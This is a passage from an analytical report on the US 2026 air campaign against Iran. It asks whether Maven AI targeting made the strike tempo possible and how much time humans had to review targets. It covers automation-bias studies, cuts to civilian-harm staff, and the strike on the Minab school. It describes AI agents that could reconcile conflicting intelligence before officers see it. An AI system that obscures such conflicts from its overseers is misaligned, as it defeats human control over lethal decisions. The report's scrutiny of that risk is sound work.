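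Using the pace as evidence that AI made it possible is circular unless people could not have reached the same pace without AI. The 2003 coalition in Iraq roughly matched the American pace of 2026. The joint American and Israeli total in 2026 was higher, but two countries' staffs and air forces produced it.

In its guide to Maven, CSIS made the stronger claim that the 1,000 targets were "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the system existed. It gave no baseline, and if the claim refers to targets hit, the 2003 figures contradict it.

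The claim may come from NGA officials whom Manson interviewed. According to Hvylya, they said that computer vision had raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had then raised it to 5,000. Hvylya describes these as targets that American forces hit, but Centcom never reported hitting anywhere near 5,000 in a day. GZERO Media (2026) describes 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system could process, which is much more plausible.

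If those figures are right, target processing did not limit the pace of strikes in the opening days. Maven could have processed 5,000 targets a day, while US forces hit about 1,000 on the first day and 250 on the second. Even without language models, Maven could have processed 1,000 a day, according to officials, which would have been enough. Staff without Maven, working at 50 to 100 targets a day, could have prepared the first day's list in 10 to 20 days. However, the officials did not define "process", and it may not include all the checks a target needs before approval.

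### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises provide better evidence for AI. Probasco reported in August 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 staff, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history.

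Part of the saving came from ordinary software. Without Maven, soldiers had to manually collect data, match munitions and seek permission to fire. Maven uses AI to highlight images, but passing a request along the chain to the firing unit requires only a shared database and a good interface. Stanley similarly said in March 2026 that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Probasco did not separate the effects of AI and ordinary software, so the hundredfold saving is an upper limit on what AI contributed.

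The exercises also tested a different kind of work from most of what was done on the first day. A time-critical cell handles targets that will soon move or disappear, so its performance is weak evidence of how long it takes to prepare a list of fixed sites. The soldiers began with simulations and then fired live rounds at practice targets, with no enemy trying to hide or shoot back. Probasco did not define "performance" or say how many targets either group handled.

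CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since then, and that features still in development in 2024 are now widely used. It still calls the comparison with 2003 the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but gives no equivalent staffing figure for Iran.

If the saving is anywhere near as large as Probasco reported, AI gave commanders a way to maintain a fast tempo with far fewer people. The 2003 coalition had relied on a very large staff to do this. Without AI, commanders in 2026 could have assigned more people, started earlier or accepted a slower pace once the prepared targets ran out.

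A commander could also do less checking. The New Arab, citing CNN, reported that analysts had not managed to update all the target information before the strikes began. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of an unreleased Pentagon review, which blamed the school strike on staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, among other failures. Staff shortages may therefore have lowered the quality of the target list rather than the number of targets hit. Defense One also warned that the push for faster AI could overwhelm planners' ability to validate data.

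### Why the rate fell and rose again

The rate of strikes changed considerably during the first ten days, though Centcom presumably had much the same version of Maven throughout. The rate fell to 250 targets on the second day, then reached about 670 a day between the seventh and tenth days.

Slow planning is unlikely to explain the fall on day two. Air tasking orders take days to prepare, so the staff must have started work on the second and third days' orders before the war began. The target list is also unlikely to have run out after one day, because US forces hit about 4,000 more targets over the next nine days.

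CSIS's explanation that Centcom was saving scarce long-range missiles fits their price of about $3.5 million for each Tomahawk or JASSM. Once the attacks had weakened Iran's air defences, aircraft could fly close enough to drop JDAMs, which are much more plentiful and cost less than $100,000 each. Munitions and access to Iranian airspace therefore explain the fall and the recovery better than AI does.

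The changes in pace show only that something other than AI was the limit on at least some days. AI may still have been necessary, since a force might need the same software on slow days and fast ones, just as it needs fuel on both.

Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon also slowed sharply after its first day. But some of the best evidence that AI can increase the flow of targets comes from Israel. According to the Israeli magazine *+972*, which Airwars cites, the air force used to run out of targets with military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", then allowed it to identify targets much faster. In Gaza, Israel then hit more than twice as many a day. *+972* also reported that operators spent very little time reviewing the system's choices, so some of the increase may have come from looser standards for what to attack.

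### How many new targets did the campaign need?

According to Centcom, US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the 38-day campaign, which gives a rough idea of how quickly they needed new targets. Any that were not ready when the war began must have been prepared during it.

| Targets ready before the war | New targets needed | New targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 316 |
| 5,000 | 8,000 | 211 |
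| 9,200 | 3,800 | 100 |
| 13,000 | 0 | 0 |

The officials' figure might imply that staff without Maven could approve at most 100 targets a day. At that rate, they would have needed about 9,200 targets ready in advance to sustain the campaign. With 5,000 ready, they would have had 8,800 in total, about two-thirds of the actual number.

CSIS thinks the original list was probably running out after about the tenth day, when Centcom's total stood at just over 5,000. Some of those 5,000 were presumably new, so the original list may have been smaller. The best numerical argument that AI made the pace possible is that, on these assumptions, the campaign needed at least twice as many new targets a day as the older methods could supply.

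The argument is still weak. The figure of under 100 a day may describe only one part of the process, such as finding targets in images. In 2003 the coalition struck far more than 100 aim points a day without modern AI, mostly because troops and pilots found the targets themselves. Some of the later targets in Iran may not have needed finding. When Trump told Cooper to destroy Iran's ballistic missile industry as well, factories that analysts had known about for years could have been added to the approved list within days.

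CSIS also points to aircraft maintenance and crew rest as possible causes of the slower pace after day ten. It says only that the rate of adding targets "likely" declined, because staff had to identify each new target, validate it and plan an attack. AI might speed up all three steps without removing the need for them.

### Did Iran run out of targets?

On 11 March Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left to target". By Cooper's count, US forces had hit just over 5,500 targets by that day. US and Israeli officials were preparing for at least two more weeks of strikes, and by 6 April US forces had hit over 7,000 more targets. Either Trump was exaggerating, or the military found or decided to accept many targets that were not on the list he had in mind.

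In May, during the ceasefire, the Pentagon drew up another target list in case the war resumed, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026). So planners could still produce new targets, but most were much harder to find, track and destroy than the earlier ones. The list included hardened underground facilities and scattered mobile missile launchers.

The fighting resumed. On 16 July, *US is bombing Iran at the heaviest rate* (McIntyre, 2026) described the bombing as the heaviest since the start of the war. Ten days later, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Cooper had advised stopping. Two anonymous sources said he had told the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the White House that the designated targets were "mostly exhausted".

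Cooper was talking about a two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, not the whole of Iran. In the same advice, he noted that US forces had left 20 per cent of their designated targets for Operation Epic Fury unstruck, and suggested striking those if Trump decided to return to major combat. If the 13,000 targets they hit were the other 80 per cent, about 3,250 were left. Striking them at the rate of late March and early April would have taken nearly 12 days.

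Some later accounts omitted this context. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the exhausted list as the designated targets "in Iran", without mentioning Hormuz or the unstruck 20 per cent. It compares Cooper's problem with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. That comparison makes the July report less informative about AI, because the American military complained of a shortage of targets decades before it had Maven.

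The exhausted list of July is therefore weak evidence about both AI and Iran's total supply of targets. The campaign covered a small area, and Cooper needed a decision from Trump before he could attack the other targets. PBS reported that in July Centcom was hitting command centres, air defence sites and launch sites. These are much the same types of target as on the first day. Some of the sites may have survived the earlier strikes, and Iran may have rebuilt others.

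The May list is better evidence of a limit on AI. Neither image-recognition software nor a language model can find a launcher inside a mountain if no sensor or report has recorded it, and processing the existing data faster would not help much. But Iran also had fewer exposed targets left by then because US and Israeli forces had hit so many. The shortage of detectable targets was therefore partly a limit of AI and partly a result of earlier strikes, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the falling strike rate.

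Munitions also influenced the July decision. Axios reported that Caine warned a shortage of air defence interceptors could make it harder to protect American forces and allies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions*, which cited the Wall Street Journal, he thought the shortage would make a return to major combat riskier but would not rule it out. A force that expects retaliation may have to slow its attacks if it is short of interceptors, even when it has plenty of bombs and targets.

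### Records that would settle the question

The Pentagon almost certainly has records that could answer most of this. Each target should have an electronic folder, and people told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data so that others can trace it. The folders for the first day's targets could show when each target entered the database, whether a person or an algorithm proposed it, and when a board validated it. AI contributed little to that day's list if most of the folders were complete before Centcom had Maven, and a lot if many began as AI suggestions in January or February 2026.

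The air tasking orders would show which resource limited the number of strikes each day. If planners left out hundreds of approved targets on 1 March because they were short of aircraft or weapons, supplying targets faster would not have raised that day's total. If they left none out and aircraft were waiting for something to attack, a shortage of targets or slow planning was limiting the strikes.

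Staffing records would help measure how much labor the software saved, but they would need to include the number of analysts and planners, the hours they spent on each target and the same figures for an earlier campaign. Manson has also called for the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Without those figures, a real gain in efficiency would look the same as a decision to check targets less.

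The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike should trace AI's role in at least one target, but it was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Findings about one target out of 1,000 would also not be enough to show what set the pace of the other strikes.

The most useful records may be old versions of the war plan for Iran. If planners in 2016, before Maven existed, already expected to hit 1,000 targets on the first day with a similar force, AI did not make that pace possible. If they expected to hit only 200 and cited a shortage of analysts, that would be much stronger evidence that AI made the difference than anything officials have offered in public.

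## How much human checking could each target get?

A thousand targets in a day works out to an average of 86 seconds between attacks, which is not how long staff had to check each one. Centcom's staff had months to check the targets they planned in advance, so they could have spent hours on each. They had much less time for targets that turned up during the campaign. Centcom has not said how long it spent on either kind.

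Versions of this calculation are common. Sandboxx's *American and Israeli forces have struck more than 6400 targets across Iran* put the two countries' combined pace at one target every 100 seconds for ten days, a reasonable description of the bombing. Peoples Dispatch's *Kill chain* goes further and argues that the drive for speed squeezes careful verification "to the vanishing point", citing the 1,000 targets in 24 hours as its example. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* asks whether a system optimised for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, can recognise outdated intelligence.

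Target reviewers can check targets in advance and work in parallel, so the pace of strikes doesn't show how long they spent on each target. Similarly, a university that hands out 1,000 degrees in a two-hour ceremony gives each student about seven seconds on stage, but its examiners marked the students' work earlier, and many of them marked at the same time.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs one hour to review a target properly. A thousand targets would then take 1,000 team-hours. To finish in one day, a headquarters would need 42 teams working round the clock, each staffed in three shifts. If it started 30 days ahead, about four teams working eight hours a day could finish in time.

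The average time available to check each target is the number of teams times the hours each team works, divided by the number of targets. The table applies this to 1,000 targets.

| Teams | Review over 30 eight-hour days | Review in one day, round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 minutes per target | 6 minutes per target |
| 20 | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes |
| 42 | 10 hours | 1 hour |

These are upper limits on the average. A headquarters with an average of ten hours available per target could still spend only five minutes on most targets.

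Many analysts can work on different targets at once, but far fewer people have the authority to approve an attack, a bottleneck the average doesn't show. If one commander set aside two hours a day for 30 days to approve 1,000 targets, each target would get 3.6 minutes. Commanders can delegate, and they have good reason to rely on work their staff has already done. Still, the final human decision that officials promise may be the step that gets the least time.

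### Where time really is short

Targets found during the operation are harder to check, but their number isn't the main reason. If Centcom had 5,000 targets ready before the war, it would have needed 211 new ones a day, and nine teams working round the clock could have checked that many at an hour per target.

But a missile launcher that leaves its hiding place may be in the open for only ten minutes, and 40 teams can't give it an hour of review in that time. They can divide some of the work, with one person checking the no-strike list while another looks for civilians nearby. Other steps depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can estimate the blast damage until someone has pinpointed the launcher and chosen a weapon.

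AI could give staff more time to check each target. If they spend eight of the ten minutes searching for records, they have two left for judgement. Software that does the search in seconds would give them nearly ten. But the commander could also keep the two minutes of judgement and attack eight minutes sooner. Chatham House quotes Cooper describing the aim as making decisions "faster than the enemy can react", which suggests that Centcom used at least some of the saved time to strike sooner.

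Old entries cause a different problem, because even a careful review goes out of date. Suppose a list has 1,000 sites, 1 per cent of them change use each year, and reviewers last checked them all five years ago. About 49 entries would now be wrong, however many hours the reviewers spent. The entry that covered the school in Minab was out of date in this way.

Rechecking takes much less work than a full review. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 entries need 250 team-hours, or about a month's work for one team. Trump's order reached Centcom nine hours and 37 minutes before the first strikes, and rechecking the whole list in that time would have taken 26 teams. Rechecking is useful only if analysts look at recent evidence, because an old entry will match the database it came from even if both are out of date.

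### What the law and US policy require

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out an attacker's duties most fully. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual contains broadly similar duties.

People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example by choosing a smaller weapon or attacking at night when a building is empty. They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian, they must call off the attack.

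The treaty does not set a minimum time for these checks. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, so the law requires more checking of a fixed building that planners have had on file for years than of a launcher that may be gone in ten minutes. Most of the first day's targets were probably more like the building, so lack of time would be a poor excuse for mistakes about them. AI may even raise the standard, because once software can compare a target list with recent imagery or public maps in minutes, it is hard to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

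People still have these duties when software recommends the target. Amir Husain, who co-wrote a book on AI and warfare, says in Angelo's *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (2026) that the laws of armed conflict hold a person accountable "no matter what level of automation" the force uses.

American policy is less specific than the treaty. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also applies to weapons, while Maven is software that suggests targets to people, so the directive probably does not determine how long an officer must spend on each suggested target.

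The US government also backs a political declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The declaration says that states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's software-buying rules to a hypothetical targeting programme. The programme's manager would have to follow the department's policy on responsible AI, but the rules don't require anyone to confirm, before work on the system begins in earnest, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. The programme could therefore comply with the rules and still deliver a system with no documented limits on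 its use or no clear way for a person to override it.

Other policies push for speed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum in June made "assurance", meaning that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars, but did not name an office to do this work or direct any money to it. In May the department went from one to eight leading AI suppliers on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in testers, lawyers or other staff. Reviewers now have to learn the typical mistakes of several suppliers' models, and new versions could arrive before they have finished.

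### Faster recommendations and shorter reviews

Craig Jones, the Newcastle University lecturer who studies military lawyers, objects to the pace of the AI software itself, which he said recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". In the interview with Angelo, he acknowledged that people make terrible intelligence errors without AI, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but argued that AI multiplies the degree of error "by orders of magnitude" because of the amount of data involved.

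If software proposes ten times as many targets and the error rate stays the same, there will be ten times as many mistakes to catch. Jones may mean that the error rate rises too, but the interview gives no figures for this. A quick recommendation can wait in a queue until somebody has time to examine it properly. It becomes dangerous if commanders expect people to review targets as quickly as the software produces them. RUSI similarly warns that when people and machines work at different paces, the technology may end up driving human decisions, even with tight safeguards.

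Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate is "exceedingly small". As a result, he said, "mistakes will be made". He did not say how much time they had or distinguish between planned and new targets. His description fits a mobile launcher well, but the staff could have had far longer to review a headquarters building that had been on Centcom's list since before the war.

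Feldstein's other criticism applies even when there is plenty of time. Software now does much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, so a design flaw such as a badly chosen threshold or a mislabelled data source can affect every recommendation that depends on it, whereas a careless analyst affects only the folders they work on. Reviewers who all use the same software may also miss the same error.

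The best-known figure for review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. An intelligence source quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) described spending 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, a system that identified people with apparent links to Hamas, and called their own role "a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They attribute the controversy to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, giving reviewers more time would have changed little, because the commanders' standard was permissive. Neither account covers how long American staff spent on targets in Iran.

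Cooper and Hawkins both give the official reply that humans make the final decision. This addresses the fear that the software was launching missiles by itself, but not Jones's and Feldstein's worry about how quickly people decide. The official reply would be true whether an officer looked at a target for five seconds or five hours.

Hawkins's claim that screening frees analysts for verification is a better reply because it implies that AI gives people more time to check. Centcom could support it by publishing the review times Manson has asked for and the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the list was extremely good or that reviewers were approving targets with little scrutiny.

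### Would a reviewer overrule the software?

More time helps only if people are willing to disagree with the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can affect even people with full authority to say no. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has raised this concern about targeting software that only advises people. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality", with people accepting whatever the machine tells them.

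*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that bias and time pressure together turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, warns in *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* that a reviewer may check whether the model's reasoning makes sense without asking whether the model has identified the target correctly. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

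In the most relevant experiment, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

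In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicted that cadets would follow its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

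The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they take as a sign of distrust. That figure is probably much too high. The number of trials used to calculate it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the calculation probably includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Too much distrust can still be dangerous. The paper cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, according to the researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

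The cadets' results are encouraging, but a real reviewer is in a harder position. The cadets decided for themselves before seeing any advice, while an analyst using Maven may see the yellow box first and never form an independent view. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook things the software fails to flag, which is the main danger when AI does the initial screening. The researchers point out that commanders could order staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Even a well-trained reviewer's mistakes would then come mostly from following orders rather than from bias.

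Experiments in medicine suggest that experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases, bad AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement.

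Half the images came with a time limit. Experts under time pressure did not make this kind of error more often, but their errors were larger because they relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. This is only modest support for Feldstein's concern, because other studies have found mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, and assessing tumour images is very different from identifying missile launchers.

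The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work. The same could happen with a targeting officer who can approve a target with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. People who care about the answer seem to check more carefully, and hopefully military targeting staff care a great deal.

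Better software may not help reviewers catch its remaining errors. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row is probably not checking the next one closely. A headquarters could test for this by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

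Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, wrote about the reviewer's role for The Washington Institute in November 2026. She considers the speed that AI brought to the campaign a real advantage, but argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, or the consequences could be harmful both operationally and strategically. This is a higher standard than Cooper's, because an officer could make every final decision, as Cooper promised, without knowing which recommendations to doubt. To meet Brennan's standard, an analyst would at least need to see where the evidence came from, how old it was and how often the software had been wrong about similar targets.

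Some future systems could make human checking impossible, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026). The paper concerns AI agents that choose which sensors to use and reconcile conflicting reports by themselves. For example, a drone might show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message asks for fuel for a different number of trucks. An agent could reconcile these before an officer sees them, and the officer would then approve or reject its conclusion without knowing that the reports had conflicted. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for this work in lethal operations. She also says it is unclear how far militaries have adopted them. Public accounts of Maven do not show that it worked this way in Iran.

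### Who was left to check

As the software got faster, the Pentagon had fewer people whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. Hvylya, summarising an investigation by The Economist, reports that Hegseth had cut the department's civilian-harm assessment staff by 90 per cent. Centcom's team had shrunk to a third of its former size. The deepest cuts were to planners and to staff in the cells that direct strikes, who had the best chance of noticing outdated intelligence before a launch. Hegseth had also fired military lawyers and loosened the rules of engagement.

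Other staff also checked targets, so having only a third of these specialists does not necessarily mean that each target got a third of the scrutiny. But the other staff may not have had the time or training to take over the specialists' work. If a full team needed 30 days to check a list of targets for civilian risks, a third of that team would need 90.

Checking after a strike matters too. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and an AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those assumptions faster. He added that militaries don't get tools designed to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask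 for them.

### Missing records

Supporters of military AI say it should make this kind of checking easier. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) reports their argument that the systems hold large amounts of data that the military can record and investigators can potentially audit. A human analyst's reasoning may leave a much smaller record.

The best-documented case so far suggests the opposite. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in Iraq during the American strikes of February 2024, when a missile or bomb hit a parked car a few metres away. Centcom's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped to identify targets in that operation. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

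When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that the technology officer had described. If the military cannot tell whether the strike hit one of the operation's AI-assisted targets, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that nobody used AI.

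Records may have improved since then. In 2025 the director of NGA, which runs Maven's image recognition, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label would help investigators only if it stayed attached when analysts copied the intelligence into a target's folder and somebody later looked for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments and says that so far they have not examined the technology used in choosing targets.

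## What did the fast opening achieve, and what did it cost civilians?

Iran fired far fewer missiles and drones after the first few days of American and Israeli strikes, but nine months later, in December 2026, the two sides were still exchanging fire and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. On the opening day, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children, in the deadliest reported strike of the war. The target record behind that strike was years out of date. Neither AI nor the pace of the campaign created that error, although either could have made it harder to catch.

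### The fall in Iranian launches

On 4 March Caine told reporters that Iran was firing 86 per cent fewer ballistic missiles than on the first day, and 73 per cent fewer attack drones than in the opening days, according to the Department of War transcript. He said Iran had fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones by then.

Most of the fall in missile launches came by about the third day. Caine added that launches had dropped 23 per cent in the previous 24 hours. For every 100 missiles Iran fired on the first day, it therefore fired 14 on the latest day and about 18 the day before, which was already a fall of more than 80 per cent. If the second day's total was between those of the first and third, Iran fired roughly 215 to 335 ballistic missiles on the first day and 30 to 45 on the fourth.

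The best outside check comes from CSIS, which added up reports from Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By the fourth day, these four Gulf states had reported 930 drones and 269 missiles, about half of Caine's totals. The rest presumably went towards Israel, Jordan, Qatar and other places. CSIS found the same steep decline, but with the sharpest part after the first four days, somewhat later than Caine's percentages imply.

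The tally is independent of Centcom but not of the coalition, because all four governments were American partners under attack. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported only intercepted missiles and drones, so any that got through there are missing from the tally.

CSIS gives three explanations for the decline in Iran's launches. American and Israeli forces were destroying Iran's stocks, factories and launchers. The strikes on Iran's leaders may have disrupted its chain of command, especially at first. Iran may also have been rationing its missiles and hiding its launchers. Hegseth unintentionally suggested a fourth explanation at the 4 March briefing, when he compared Iran to a football team that had scripted its first 20 plays. If Iran had planned a huge opening salvo, launches would have fallen afterwards even without the bombing.

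Lost launchers alone probably don't explain the early drop in launches. Israel reported that 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day, but launches had already fallen by more than 70 per cent by the third day. Confusion, caution or a planned opening salvo must also have contributed. Confusion would still count as a result of the fast opening, since the strikes on Iran's leaders came at the start.

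The fall in Iran's missile fire reduced the danger to people within range, whatever its cause. If Iran had kept up its first-day rate for four days, it would have fired about 360 to 840 more ballistic missiles than it did. At the interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent that some Gulf states reported, about 35 to 170 of those would have got through. This is a generous estimate of what the strikes prevented, because Iran may never have intended to keep firing at that rate.

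The remaining launches also did damage out of proportion to their number, and Iran could cause a great deal of economic harm with a small fraction of its opening salvo. Kuwait reported a resurgence on the fifteenth day, and attacks on Saudi Arabia increased after the first week. Nearly 70 per cent of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or particular oil facilities.

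### The war nine months later

On 4 March Hegseth predicted that American and Israeli aircraft would have "complete control of Iranian skies" within a week. He also said that the Iranian navy was "no more" and that the United States had taken control of Iran's waterways. Caine reported more than 20 Iranian naval vessels destroyed.

The war now centers on Iran's waterways. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks between the US and Iran were stalled, although the two countries had signed a memorandum in June meant to end the fighting. They were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the early stages. The US said it was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian official commented that day on a downed American F-16. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported Iran's claim in early December that more tankers had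 hit sea mines in the strait despite American military protection. Trump said at about the same time that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News.

The conflict has also spread. In late November, ABC News reported that fighting had intensified in Yemen, where the Iranian-backed Houthi movement was repeatedly attacking Saudi oil sites and transport. In Iran, Khamenei's son has replaced him as leader. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections.

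Caine's figures could still be accurate, because Iran can lay mines without its large warships and frighten shipping companies with the launchers it has left after losing most of them. Iran had means of continuing the war other than the targets that Centcom could count and destroy.

Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised when the war did not bear this out. He said that militaries use AI targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that those systems don't assess whether hitting more targets leads to success.

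Hegseth's public statements support him. Hegseth compared the campaign's output with that of Iraq in 2003 and Israel's war of June 2025, and offered the comparisons as proof that America was "winning decisively". But at the same briefing he said this was "not a mission accomplished situation", and Caine called the operation "far from over". Caine's stated objectives were limited to Iran's missiles, its navy and its ability to rebuild. A commander could achieve most of that quickly without believing it would make Iran concede.

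The stalemate also doesn't show that a slower opening would have worked better, since it would have given Iran more time to disperse its launchers and fire its missiles. The past nine months are, however, evidence against the original theory of shock and awe. Iran kept fighting after the opening attack killed its supreme leader and hit well over a thousand targets in a day.

### The strike on the school

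Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval site. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school building was inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Girls and boys studied there on separate floors, though many reports call it a girls' school.

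The operation began on a Saturday, which is a working day in Iran, and the first strikes came at 9:45 a.m., when children were in class. Staff at the school learned that Tehran was under attack, decided at about 11:00 to close, and began phoning parents. Missiles started hitting the area at about 11:22, according to a reconstruction that Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture published in July. Nine strikes landed in a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. Some parents had already arrived to collect their children, while others were stuck in traffic.

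Accounts of what happened next differ. The Iranian Red Crescent said the school was bombed twice, 40 minutes apart, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *CNN* (2026). Other accounts put a second round of strikes in the area at about 2:30 p.m. Iranian media had by then been reporting an attack on a school for about 40 minutes, so Forensic Architecture argues that US forces had a chance to reassess the site before striking again.

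### How many people died

The published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 175. On 11 March, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, citing Iranian state media. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths two weeks later, including more than 100 children under 12. Anadolu Ajansı later gave 168 as the number of children killed, which is almost certainly a mistake.

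The most reliable death toll is probably 156, the figure O'Connor used in November. Minab's prosecutor, an Iranian official with no reason to understate the number, announced it as the final toll in April after weeks of identifying remains. It consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a worker from a nearby clinic and an unborn child. Officials also presumed that three more children, whose remains searchers never found, were dead.

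The strike on the school was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). US forces also reportedly hit a sports hall in the southern town of Lamerd shortly afterwards. On 8 April, according to Klare, the White House claimed that all 13,000 targets struck up to then were legitimate military ones. News organisations had already documented the destruction of civilian facilities, and the claim cannot be right if the school was one of the 13,000 targets.

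### Who fired the missile

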